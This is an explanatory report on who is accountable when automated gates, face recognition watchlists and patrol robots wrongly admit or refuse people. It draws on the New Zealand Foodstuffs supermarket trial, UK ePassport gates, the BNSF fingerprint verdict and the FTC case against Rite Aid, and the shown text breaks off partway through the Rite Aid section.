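# Who is accountable when AI-enabled gates, patrol robots and sensors decide who may enter

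## How do automated gates, patrol robots and sensors decide who gets in?

Physical access control means deciding who may enter a building, a site or a country, and enforcing that decision with a lock, a barrier or a person. Guards and receptionists once did all of this by looking at a face or a pass. Electronic badges took over much of the routine work, and software that recognises faces, number plates, objects and movements has since taken over more, so a gate can now turn someone away before any person has looked at the case. Some of these decisions are wrong, leaving an employee locked out or leading a guard to remove the wrong shopper from a supermarket. Someone then has to answer for the mistake, whether the organisation that runs the site, the companies that supplied the equipment, or the guards and control-room staff who acted on its output. Who is accountable depends largely on who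 made the choices at each step, and people make many of those choices long before anyone reaches the gate.

### From the sensor to the lock

An ordinary controlled door needs no artificial intelligence (AI). The Security Industry Association's *RISE Resource 11* (2024) lists its parts: a credential such as a card, a reader, a lock, a switch that registers whether the door is open, a device for letting people out, and a controller. When someone holds up a card, the reader sends the card's data to the controller, which is a small computer. According to the US government primer *Physical Access Control Systems 101*, the controller checks whether the card is in its records, makes the access decision and sends it to the door.

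A face never looks exactly the same twice, so face recognition has to measure degrees of resemblance. *A Tale of Two Errors*, from NIST, the US standards agency that tests such software, describes the procedure. At enrolment, the system turns pictures of a person into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. When the person returns, the system makes a new template and compares it with the old one to produce a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and the choice involves a trade-off between two kinds of error. Raising it reduces false matches, where the system treats two different people as the same person, but increases false rejections, where it fails to recognise someone entitled to enter. Lowering it has the opposite effect.

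After the system finds a match, a rule determines what happens next, such as opening the lock, sounding an alarm or sending a message to a guard. A lock, barrier, guard or robot then carries out that action. Car parks use the same sequence, but the system matches a number plate instead of a face and controls a barrier instead of a lock.

Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes one such process from start to finish. Foodstuffs is the franchisor of more than 300 New Zealand supermarkets, some of which use face recognition to spot people who have previously assaulted staff, stolen valuable goods or broken a ban. After an incident, two authorised members of staff check that the person meets the criteria and that the picture is good enough, then add the face to that shop's own watchlist, where an offender can remain for up to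 two years. The system makes a template of every face that enters the shop and compares it with the list. If the score is below 93%, the system deletes the image within 60 seconds. At 93% or more, it sends an alert, and two trained members of staff must then compare the images. Staff respond, sometimes with the help of contracted guards, only if both confirm the match.

The 93% "accuracy level" in the assessment measures resemblance on the software's own scale, not the share of alerts that are correct. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* counted 1,742 alerts during a seven-month trial at 25 shops in 2024, when the setting was 90% or slightly higher. Of these, 1,208 (69%) were confirmed matches. The cameras made about 226 million face scans, including repeat scans of the same people, so there was roughly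 one alert for every 130,000 scans.

### Admitted, refused or sent elsewhere

The simplest gates either open or stay shut. Many gates can also send the person to somebody who can look again. The UK's ePassport gates work this way. They compare a live photograph of the traveller with the image on the passport's chip, according to the official definition cited in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024). Neal, then the chief inspector of borders, writes that a roving officer watches the queue, a monitoring officer follows the gates on a screen, and a referrals officer deals face to face with travellers the gates have not accepted.

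A referral is not a refusal of entry, and it may have little to do with the traveller's face. The British government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, lists common reasons: a changed appearance, a damaged chip, a missing digital travel permission, a fault in the gate, or the need to establish how a child is related to the accompanying adult. Border Force, the agency that runs the gates, warns there that it may not always be able to explain the reason in detail, for national security reasons. During the 2023 inspection, Neal found that some travellers were still going to the referrals desk after the Home Office had granted them permission to stay, because its systems held out-of-date entries.

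Physical conditions at the gate also affect whether it recognizes someone. Greg Fiumara, the fingerprint researcher who wrote NIST's article, tried one US border kiosk after another without success. A kiosk in a corner finally worked because less light reflected off Fiumara's shaved head there.

Anyone can walk into a shop by default, and an alert does not itself stop them. According to *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy* by Facewatch, a British company that supplies alerts to shops, the person who receives an alert compares the images and either clicks "no match", which deletes the alert, or follows the shop's own procedure, which can range from no action to an intervention. Two shops with the same software and the same alert can therefore treat the same customer quite differently. The wording of the alert may also matter. In a face recognition scheme at Foodstuffs' South Island counterpart,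 staff see a name, a camera image and a label, either "High Risk" or "Extreme Threat", according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*.

### The main kinds of system

| System | What the software compares | What stops a person |
|---|---|---|
| Verification at a staff door or border gate | One live face or fingerprint with one stored record | The absence of a match |
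| Watchlist matching at a shop entrance | Every passing face with a list | A match, usually after a staff check |
| Detection of weapons or unusual behaviour | Sensor readings or movements with a pattern | An alarm, then a search or a question |
| Patrol robot or talking camera | A person's presence with the rules for that place and hour | A spoken challenge, then a guard or the police |

Verification and watchlist matching use similar software, but their errors have opposite effects. When a staff door verifies identity, a false match lets a stranger in and a false rejection keeps an employee out. When a shop checks faces against a watchlist, a false match can send a guard to an innocent customer, and a missed match lets someone on the list walk in. The thresholds also have to differ. NIST points out that a false-match rate that suits a phone could cause many disruptions a day at a busy airport.

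Systems that detect weapons or unusual behaviour do not identify people. Foodstuffs considered both and rejected them because neither picks out a known offender. Their alarms give someone a reason to look more closely. Security Management's *From Guards to Guardians* describes an imagined case in which, at 3:42 a.m., software flags a person who keeps approaching a side entrance in the rain and retreating. An analyst in the control room watches the video, checks the door logs and concludes that the person may only be looking for shelter.

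A patrol robot carries such sensors around a site and can also speak to people. Fixed equipment can challenge people too. Security Management's *Risk vs. Reward* describes a camera system sold by Verkada, a US vendor, that tells an intruder through a loudspeaker to leave. If the intruder stays, the system can compose a second message that mentions a detail such as a black backpack, and then trigger an alarm or notify the police. Unlike a loudspeaker, a robot can also get in someone's way.

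### Deciding at the edge

Edge devices make many of these decisions. These are readers, controllers, cameras or robots that decide on the spot instead of querying a central server. The practice is older than AI. Campus ID News describes card systems in which the reader checks the first digits of the card number and rejects a card from another organisation without querying anything else. If the digits are right, the reader passes the number to a panel, which looks it up in a list in its own memory. The US military's building criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF*, describe a similar arrangement where each local panel holds the logic for the devices attached to it.

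Local decisions are attractive mainly because doors keep working when the network fails. They are also quick, and with face recognition the images need not leave the building. Designs can combine local and cloud processing. In a 2020 Facewatch product, a small computer in the shop converted the camera images, while the watchlist was stored in the cloud, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch, Vista CCTV deliver GDPR compliant biometric surveillance solution for retail, hospitality*.

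A local copy of the access list can be out of date. Suppose a company dismisses someone at noon, but the panel at the back door doesn't fetch its new list until midnight. The person's card still opens the door all afternoon, even though the panel is working as designed. *Physical Access Control Systems 101* reports that US federal agencies with separate systems at each site had delays in cancelling credentials and could not compare logs across the organisation.

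### What is in use in 2026

The Entry/Exit System at the European Union's borders has been fully operational since April 2026, according to the European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026). It registers non-EU travellers on short stays and replaces passport stamping. Face recognition is also spreading at ordinary doors. HID, which makes access control equipment, launched face recognition readers across North America in July, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *HID Expands Biometric Access Portfolio with North American Launch* (2026). Burt's *Alcatraz expands biometric access control feature set, customer base* (2026) lists the University of Kentucky among the new sites of a rival product.

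More than 125 companies in British retail use Facewatch's live facial recognition system, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. Facewatch told Asian Trader that it had sent retailers almost 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026. Tesco plans to use face recognition across about 3,000 shops, but only on recorded footage, according to Big Brother Watch's *Daily Mail – Tesco to use non-live facial recognition* (2026), a campaign group's note on the press coverage. Searching old recordings doesn't stop anyone at the door, though it could supply a face for a list used to turn people away.

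The newest products are AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Vendors now offer agents to sort incidents, clear false alarms and validate access events, although *Risk vs. Reward* says the technology is still in its very early stages. Some agents need a person's approval. Acre Via, an agent inside a door control system, can create a cardholder or change someone's access level, but SiliconANGLE's *Acre Security launches Acre Via AI assistant for physical access control systems* (2026) reports that no change takes effect until a person confirms it.

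Other products aim to keep most events from reaching a person. *Cleared Is Not Secured*, a white paper from the vendor Ambient.ai, claims that up to 95% fewer door alarms reach the control room. In SecurityInfoWatch's *When Access Control Gets a Brain*, Josh Dempsey, head of sales at the security company Interface Systems, reports that an automated perimeter guard activated 23,810 times at 29 sites. He says 96% of the incidents ended after automatic spoken warnings, which left about 950 for a person. Both companies have a product to sell, and neither figure measures how many of the alarms deserved attention or how many of the people warned off had a right to be there.

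### The parties to a decision

The operator is the organisation that controls the site and chooses to use the system, such as a supermarket, employer or border agency. (Some manuals use "operator" for the person at the screen.) The vendor makes or supplies the system; Foodstuffs' vendor is Vix Vizion, an Australian company. An integrator often works between the two, installing, connecting and configuring equipment from several vendors, and the customer may never notice the choices it makes. Dempsey, who works for an integrator, writes that advanced features often go unprogrammed because the integrator's hours cost too much, and that the customer ends up with about 60% of what was promised in the demonstration.

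Watchlists bring in another party, the list supplier. Each Foodstuffs shop keeps its own list and shares it with no other shop. But Facewatch runs a shared national list, and a shop can receive an alert about someone whom a different organisation uploaded, according to the *Closure letter* from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator. A shop may therefore confront a person about an incident that none of its own staff saw. Facewatch presents itself as the list's data controller, the party responsible under data protection law for how and why personal data is used. It tells its customers that they need not worry about responsibility for the decision to share.

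The guards may work for the operator or for a contractor. The reviewer, who checks a machine's alert or refusal, may be a shop assistant, a border officer or an analyst in a distant control room. The person seeking entry typically has no contract with the vendor, the integrator, the list supplier or the guard company, and may know only the name on the building.

### Causing a harm, answering for it and paying for it

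Suppose a guard escorts the wrong woman out of a shop. Another retailer had uploaded a blurred picture to a shared list, the vendor's software gave her face a high match score, the operator had set a low threshold, and the reviewer confirmed the match after a glance. The retailer, vendor, operator, reviewer and guard all helped cause the harm, and she might not have been removed if any one of them had acted differently.

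Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. It can rest on a party that contributed little to the error. Foodstuffs accepts this in broad terms in its assessment, which says the company and its shops take "100% ownership, accountability and responsibility" for using the system in a compliant way. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate someone or pay a penalty, and it depends on local law, the contracts and what the injured person can prove. A shop might owe the woman an explanation and an apology even if no court would award her money. A company can also be liable for what its guard did even if its managers knew nothing about it.

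A machine can contribute to an error, but nobody can obtain an explanation or a payment from it. Lawyers and security advisers who spoke to *Security Management* expect courts to treat an AI agent much like a person acting on someone else's behalf, so the company deploying it would almost certainly be responsible for its errors. They cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to honour the refund the chatbot had offered. That dispute involved one company and one customer, whereas the operator of a gate may also have a vendor, an integrator, a list supplier and a guard contractor to blame.

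## How do wrong decisions arise, and who could have prevented them?

Who could have prevented an error depends on where it began, because each party controls a different part of the system. A supermarket that buys face recognition software cannot retrain it, and the vendor cannot know whether a man on the supermarket's watchlist stole anything. The table sorts errors by where they begin. Errors from any of these sources can keep out someone entitled to enter or admit someone who is not.

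| Where the error starts | Person wrongly stopped | Person wrongly admitted | Who had the means to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching software | A customer resembles someone on a watchlist | A stranger resembles an employee | Vendor |
| Threshold | Too low for a watchlist, or too high for a staff door | Too high for a watchlist, or too low for a staff door | Whoever set it |
| List entry | A shop lists someone who did nothing | A blurred picture matches nobody | Whoever enrolled the person |
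| Camera and light | Glare hides an employee's face | A banned customer passes in shadow | Integrator, and later the operator |
| Disconnected or outdated device | A new employee is missing from an old list | A dismissed employee is still on it | Operator or maintenance contractor |
| Deception | A check for masks rejects a genuine employee | An intruder holds up a photograph | Vendor and operator |

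One incident may have several of the causes in the table. For example, a blurred picture is more likely to produce a false match when the threshold is low. Staff can also make mistakes, such as ejecting the wrong customer after a correct alert.

### The matching software

The main public evidence about the software comes from NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which runs many companies' algorithms on the same photographs. In its verification test, which had more than 350 entries, an algorithm from the vendor Iris ID placed 112th in a category of border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. With the threshold set to allow one false match in a million comparisons, the algorithm failed to match 1.08% of the pairs that showed the same person.

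Another part tests identification, where the algorithm searches a whole database for a face. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people who were in the database, at a setting where 0.1% of searches for people outside it produced a false match. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, reported in August that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer identification errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry. It also came first in a search of 12 million identities.

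The 0.1% in NEC's result applies to every search. If 10,000 people who were not in the database walked past a camera at that setting, about ten would set off a false alert.

Some groups suffer more errors than others, and the cause depends on the type of error. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, failures to recognise someone depend strongly on picture quality. They rise when dark skin gets too little light or fair skin too much, and when the camera is not adjusted for very tall or very short people. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm may give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. This can happen when the vendor trained it on too few faces from that group. An integrator can reduce the first type of error by adjusting the lighting or camera, but only the vendor can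 retrain the algorithm to address the second.

Laboratory results don't transfer directly to a shop entrance. NIST measures these group differences in false matches using high-quality, front-facing portraits, whereas shoppers look down at their phones and walk through shadows. The New Zealand inquiry into Foodstuffs noted that lighting, movement and partly covered faces could affect accuracy, according to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*. Staff in Foodstuffs North Island's trial shops confirmed only 69% of the alerts, although the retailer cites a NIST finding that the software it uses is highly accurate on unposed pictures.

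### Why most alerts can be false

A watchlist system can be right in nearly every comparison and still send mostly false alerts. Suppose 10,000 people a day enter a shop that has 500 people on its watchlist. The system compares every visitor with every entry, which makes 5 million comparisons. If the false match rate is one in a million per comparison, the shop gets about 5 false alerts a day. If two listed people also visit each day and the system detects 90% of such visits, it sends an average of 1.8 correct alerts a day. Only about 26% of all alerts (1.8 out of 6.8) are then correct.

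This happens because almost no one who enters is on the list, so even a tiny error rate applies to thousands of innocent people. The share of visitors who are on the list, called the base rate, is 2 in 10,000 in this shop.

A similarity score does not take the base rate into account, and NIST warns against reading it as the probability of a match. This mistake is easy to make. Even the New Zealand Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* described the alert threshold as a "92.5% likelihood of the images matching". In the imaginary shop, a guard who took a score of 93% to mean a 93% chance of a match would be wrong about most of the people the system flagged.

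The next table shows what happens when someone changes the threshold or the list. The figures for the stricter threshold are assumptions, because the real trade-off depends on the software and the cameras.

| Setting | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct | Listed visitors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 1.8 | 26% | 0.2 |
| Stricter threshold (one false match in ten million, 80% detected) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 76% | 0.4 |
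| List cut to 100 people | 1 | 1.8 | 64% | 0.2 |
| List extended to 5,000 people | 50 | 1.8 | 3% | 0.2 |

The stricter threshold removes nine out of ten false alerts, but the shop misses a listed person every two or three days instead of every five. If that person is violent, a member of staff may be hurt as a result. Shortening the list carries no such risk as long as the people removed were not going to come back. The last row is calculated as if the 4,500 extra people never visit this shop, which is plausible if they offended in another city.

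The operator usually decides the threshold, though it may keep the value that the vendor or integrator chose. In New Zealand, the evaluator and the regulator both pressed for a higher threshold. Foodstuffs raised its setting from 90% to 92.5% during the trial and later to 93%. According to interest.co.nz, the Commissioner suggested that 94% might be appropriate for permanent use. Whoever enrols people controls the length of the list. When shops share a list, other companies can lengthen it, and each shop then gets more false alerts without having changed anything itself.

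The calculation assumes one scan per visitor, but a camera may scan the same person several times, with a new chance of error each time. It also treats a search as a series of separate comparisons, but NIST notes that some algorithms work differently. Most importantly, it assumes the same false match rate for everybody. NIST says that differences between groups grow when the affected group is present both on the list and among the people passing the camera. If strangers from one group matched each other ten times as often as average, and nearly all the customers and listed people belonged to that group, the shop would get around 50 false alerts a day instead of 5. Unless somebody had measured the difference between groups, the operator would see only that the system was producing unusually many alerts.

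### A staff door has the opposite problem

If employees at a large workplace made 10,000 entries a day and the face reader wrongly rejected 1% of them, which is close to the rate for the Iris ID algorithm, there would be 100 wrongful refusals a day. That is twenty times the number of false alerts in the shop. If the reader also rejected five strangers, 100 of the 105 refusals would still affect people with a right to enter.

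Each of these errors usually does less harm than a false alert. The employee tries again, uses a card or asks at reception, and nobody accuses them of theft. A guard at this door should start by assuming that a rejected person probably works there. The operator can reduce rejections by lowering the threshold, which increases false matches, or it can provide another way in.

Even with the same vendor software, the risk of admitting a stranger also depends on whether the operator requires a card. With a card, the system compares the face with only one record. If one comparison in a million gives a false match, a stranger with a stolen card would almost never get through by chance. Some operators prefer a door that needs no card and compares each face with all the staff records. With 5,000 employees on file, the system makes 5,000 comparisons, and the stranger's chance of admission rises to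 about 1 in 200.

### Who put the person on the list

Better software cannot correct a false accusation. If a shop assistant adds the wrong customer to the watchlist after a theft, the system will recognise that customer accurately on every later visit. In the worked example, the alerts from those visits would count as correct. A "confirmed match" likewise means only that staff thought the customer was the person in the picture, not that the person in the picture did anything wrong.

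Whoever enrols a person has the best chance to prevent a mistaken listing, because they can still look at the evidence. In Foodstuffs North Island shops, staff must reasonably believe, on supporting evidence, that someone meets the criteria, but they do not need a conviction or a police decision. They may not enrol anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. The shops review entries every quarter and remove those with poor pictures, too many false alerts or signs of bias. People can also ask for removal, but their request should give the shop, the date, the time and a description of the incident, and someone listed by mistake may know none of these.

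Foodstuffs lets its shops scan people at the entrance with either dedicated face recognition cameras or their existing security cameras. Security cameras may hang high above an aisle to show what people do with their hands, which is a poor angle for a face. Before the system goes live, an integrator can test either kind of camera with people of different heights and skin tones, at midday and after dark. But conditions change afterwards. For example, the operator may put up a bright display beside the entrance months after the integrator has left, and only the operator is there to notice that alerts have changed.

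### What happened in the New Zealand supermarkets

The Foodstuffs North Island trial produced unusually detailed figures from real shops. Its roughly 226 million face scans led to 1,742 alerts, or about one per shop every three days, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them. Alerts were far rarer than in the worked example, and a larger share of them were correct. Each shop limited its own list to serious offenders and their accomplices. Some of the 534 unconfirmed alerts may also have been correct, since staff may not always have managed to check. Nobody counted how many people on the lists the cameras missed.

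Scarlatti, the analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate its facial recognition trial, found that staff approached someone after about half of the alerts. Staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024).

Foodstuffs said it was right more than 98% of the time, based on the 1,742 alerts. But an alert that staff ignore cannot lead to a wrongful approach. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* made this objection before the final results came out, and divided the five errors then known by about 875 approaches to get an error rate of 1 in 175. The same calculation with nine errors gives roughly 1 in 100, which is more relevant to someone stopped by a guard than the rate per alert.

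Even nine may be too low. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, quotes the Commissioner's full report on up to 13 cases where the checking process failed, either because staff skipped the second check or because they later found they had the wrong person. In another 104 cases, the shops' notes did not make clear whether the person was a match, whether staff approached them, or both. Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures. That is an upper limit, because an unclear note does not prove a wrongful approach. If all of them had been wrongful approaches, the rate would have been above one in eight. The shops could have settled the matter by keeping better notes.

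Scarlatti attributed all nine errors to failures in the human process. This is true in the sense that careful staff could have stopped each one, but other people had earlier chances to do so. According to Sagen, the Commissioner found that Foodstuffs should have checked its lists for poor pictures before the trial began, and named this failure as one of four factors behind a serious misidentification. interest.co.nz reports that the handheld devices showed staff an extreme close-up of the face without hair or clothing, which made it harder to find the right person in a busy shop. Shop assistants could not change the pictures on the list or the device. The Commissioner recommended larger images.

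In the best-known case, staff in Rotorua banned a Māori woman from a supermarket even though she had shown identification, according to Consumer NZ. She took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024, arguing that the technology was discriminatory, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). One case cannot show whether the system made more errors with Māori customers, and neither could the trial, because Foodstuffs, citing privacy, had not recorded the ethnicity of the people it misidentified. The software's makers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) concludes that bias against Māori and Pacific people remains possible. The Commissioner told Foodstuffs to monitor the effect of skin tone.

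The Commissioner nevertheless found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act and had reduced serious violence. Scarlatti estimated a 16% reduction in serious harm, or about 100 incidents avoided, and put the total at 369 by July 2026. Critics doubt the size of the effect. Consumer NZ pointed out that the preliminary claim of 130 avoided incidents in 25 shops equalled the number Foodstuffs had reported from all 320 shops in an earlier six-month period. Sagen adds that the comparison shops stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely more on changes over time. The evaluator thought face recognition most likely makes false approaches more common, because staff approach more people. A higher threshold would spare some people a false approach but let some offenders through. Foodstuffs, as the operator, makes that choice for both its customers and its staff.

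### Lost connections and old rules

When a door loses its connection, it can keep using its last copy of the access list, refuse everyone or open for everyone. Somebody has to choose one of these beforehand, and each leads to different errors. With an old list, the door can reject someone who started work that morning or admit an employee dismissed at noon. If it refuses everyone, it keeps out intruders but also the people who came to repair it.

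Something like this reportedly happened to Facebook on 4 October 2021. A command accidentally took down all the connections in the company's global network, and because of a bug, the tool that should have stopped the command failed to do so, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The outage lasted from late morning until the evening on the US East Coast. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* reports that employees who came to help told the *New York Times* they could not get into the buildings because their badges had stopped working, and that security engineers could not reach the server areas. This kind of failure can happen without AI. An operator can guard against it by storing the access list at the door, keeping mechanical keys, or authorising staff to admit people they can identify. It can also test a door once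 a year by disconnecting it.

Gradual deterioration is harder to notice than an outage. In *AI agents could help secure connected physical security systems*, an article in the trade magazine asmag, Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender describes cameras and door controllers that customers install and then forget for years, and whose software is rarely updated. After the integrator hands over the site, it may be unclear whether the customer, its IT department, the integrator or a service company should maintain these devices. Any of the four could have prevented the resulting error, but each may have believed it was somebody else's job.

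### Deceiving the sensor

To get past a face reader on a staff door, an intruder has to look like a particular employee, perhaps by using a mask or a photograph on a phone. A banned shopper only has to avoid being recognised, and a cap and a lowered head may be enough. Vendors can make software that checks whether a real face is in front of the camera. NIST tests such software separately from ordinary face recognition, and has another test for detecting morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. A high rank for face recognition accuracy is therefore no evidence that a reader will reject a photograph. An operator has to ask about that separately, and then make sure that the integrator has switched the feature on.

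An employee's twin could fool a face-recognition gate without a disguise. NIST (2022) examined whether algorithms can tell twins apart. An operator worried about this can require a code as well as a face, which is easier than waiting for better software.

An intruder may also ignore the camera and attack the device behind it. Zugec says many devices still have their factory password. Anyone who knows it might be able to add their own face to the list, and the door would then admit them without any error in the face comparison. The integrator could have changed the password during installation, and the operator could have confirmed the change.

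## Can the operator of a site pass responsibility to the contractor who runs its gate?

An operator can hire a contractor to run its gate and make the contractor promise to obey the law. If something goes wrong, that promise may help the operator recover money from the contractor, but it does not bind the person at the gate, who never agreed to it. A large American railway tried to convince a jury that its gate contractor was responsible, and lost. Regulators in the United States and Australia have also acted against shops over face recognition systems that other companies supplied.

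### Fingerprints at the rail yard

BNSF Railway has four yards in Illinois where trailers and containers move between trucks and trains. It hired a company called Remprex to install and manage automated gates there. Matthew Kennelly, the federal judge in the case, describes how the gates worked in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of March 2022. Drivers passed through a portal that photographed their trucks, then stopped at a kiosk. The kiosk sent unregistered drivers to a nearby building, where a clerk scanned their fingerprints. On later visits, drivers entered a number and put a finger on the scanner.

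Richard Rogers, who drove to the yards for a logistics company, sued BNSF in April 2019. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act bars a company from collecting or otherwise obtaining people's fingerprints until it has told them in writing why it wants the prints and how long it will keep them, and has received their written permission. The clerks had skipped these steps. BNSF replied that only Remprex's employees had collected fingerprints, so Rogers should have sued Remprex.

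Kennelly refused BNSF's request for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. BNSF had admitted that Remprex took direction from it on managing the gates, and there were signs in the email records that BNSF's own employees had helped to register drivers. Because the evidence conflicted, a jury would have to decide whether BNSF was responsible.

Eight days before the trial, BNSF tried to exclude any argument that it could be liable for another company's acts. Kennelly's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Defendant's Motion in Limine 1* (2022) rejected the request. Illinois common law makes companies liable for the acts of their agents, and nothing in the Act removes that liability. BNSF's lawyer had already conceded that a company would be liable for its employees' acts, and Kennelly found no basis in the Act for treating an outside firm differently. Kennelly also held that a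 company "otherwise obtains" fingerprints when it hires someone else to collect data it has decided it needs. On that reading, BNSF could have broken the law itself, whether or not Remprex was its agent.

The contract gave BNSF a reasonable defence. Kennelly's June 2023 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, which reviews the trial, reports that the contract called Remprex an independent contractor, let it use its "own manner and methods" and required it to keep up with changes in the law. One BNSF employee testified that the railway had never operated or overseen the system. Firewalls separated the fingerprint database from BNSF's computers.

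But other testimony suggested that BNSF controlled the use of biometrics at the gates. BNSF had required biometrics when it invited bids for the gates in about 2006, and it had bought the kiosks, gate arms and fingerprint scanners. Timothy Ash of Remprex told the jury that BNSF would have had to decide whether a driver could decline to give fingerprints. He added that BNSF sometimes chose to skip the fingerprint check, and that it was "calling the shots". Chuck Burris, a BNSF employee, agreed that the railway "could have directed" Remprex to turn off the biometrics. It did not do so until March 2020, nearly a year after Rogers sued, and Burris gave COVID-19 and the lawsuit as the reasons.

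The jury took only an hour, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *$228M Verdict First Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Trial*. In October 2022, the jury found that BNSF had recklessly or intentionally broken the law 45,600 times, the number of registered drivers estimated by BNSF's own expert. At $5,000 per violation, the judgment came to $228 million. Rogers's lawyers wanted to count each finger and each later scan, which would have brought the total to 1,171,608 violations and nearly $5.9 billion. Kennelly did not let them, because they had revealed the figure too late for BNSF to respond.

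In June 2023 Judge Kennelly upheld the finding against BNSF but cancelled the award. The Illinois Supreme Court had indicated after the trial that damages under the Act are discretionary, so Kennelly ordered a new trial solely for a jury to set the amount. BNSF then settled for $75 million, an average of about $1,000 per person, according to FreightWaves' *Settlement of case involving BNSF's use of trucker biometrics set at $75M*. Wood (2024) reported in *BNSF's $75M BIPA Deal With Truckers Nears Final OK* that the deal was close to final approval in June 2024.

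BNSF had also sued Remprex. An operator that loses to the public can still argue with its contractor about who should bear the cost. The clause about keeping up with the law might have helped BNSF in that dispute, but it was no defence against the drivers. Kennelly thought the jury could reasonably hold reliance on the clause against BNSF, because a railway with its own legal department had left compliance to a new firm that had two employees when BNSF chose it.

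The case was about consent to data collection. The drivers did not claim that a gate had wrongly turned them away, and the Act would not have compensated them if one had, so the fixed sum of $5,000 has no bearing on a wrongful refusal. Signed consent forms would have given BNSF a good defence under the Act, however often the scanners failed. Kennelly's reasoning about contractors is more widely useful because it comes from the general law of agency. But these are one trial judge's rulings under Illinois law, and other courts do not have to follow them.

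### When a company answers for its contractor

In common-law countries, a company is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, but not for those of an independent contractor. If a plumber runs someone over on the way to repair a shop's toilet, the shop does not have to pay. Courts make exceptions, and several could apply to a contractor who runs a gate.

In the BNSF case, the ground for liability was **control**. The jury had to decide whether BNSF had the right to control how Remprex collected fingerprints. That right was enough, even if BNSF seldom used it, and calling Remprex an "independent contractor" in the contract did not settle the question. BNSF also argued that it had never authorised Remprex to break the law. Judge Kennelly replied that, under that argument, companies could escape liability for their agents unless they had specifically told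 them to do something illegal. Remprex broke the law while doing its assigned job of collecting fingerprints.

A supermarket that gives contract guards a watchlist, a device and instructions on whom to approach has at least as much control as BNSF had. The argument for holding the operator responsible is weaker against a small landlord who hires a security firm and lets it choose the cameras, the watchlist and the rules.

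Some duties are **non-delegable**. The party that owes such a duty can pay someone else to do the work, but it remains liable if that person is careless, even if it chose a good contractor and had no control over the details. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent. Lord Sumption linked such duties to people who are vulnerable or dependent, are in the defendant's custody or care, and have no say in how the defendant carries out its task. A shopper who can walk away hardly fits this description. The fit is closer if guards have locked the shopper in a back room after a false alert, although this is an argument by analogy and not settled law.

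Whoever controls a building or piece of land owes an **occupier's duty** to the people who visit it. In England and Wales, the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 requires reasonable care to keep visitors reasonably safe. This duty covers a barrier that comes down on a pedestrian, but usually not one that merely stays shut, because the driver is delayed rather than hurt. Under the Act, an occupier is not liable for a contractor's faulty construction, maintenance or repair work if it acted reasonably in hiring the contractor and took reasonable steps to check that the contractor was competent and had done the work properly. An operator that hired a reputable integrator, tested the barrier and kept the results is therefore in a much better position than one that never checked the work.

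A person wrongly refused entry therefore often has to rely on some other claim. A customer may sue for false imprisonment if a guard detained them, for defamation if staff called them a thief in front of others, or for discrimination. An employee or ticket holder may have a claim under a contract. Someone who was politely asked to leave a shop may have no claim for damages. This is one reason regulators matter so much here, since they can act on a pattern of errors that would not be worth any single customer's time in court.

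### What Rite Aid had failed to do

In December 2023 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, according to the FTC's announcement. The agency accused Rite Aid of unfair practices because of what the company itself had failed to do, so it did not need to prove that anyone was Rite Aid's agent.

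Two vendors supplied the software and ran it at Rite Aid's direction. But according to the FTC's complaint (2023), Rite Aid made most of the important choices. It chose the alert threshold in consultation with its vendors. It trained security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible", put at least tens of thousands of people on its list and generally kept their pictures indefinitely. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person and ask them to leave, and to call the police if they refused.

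Rite Aid also shared its list across the country. One entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops. Another entry, from a shop in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

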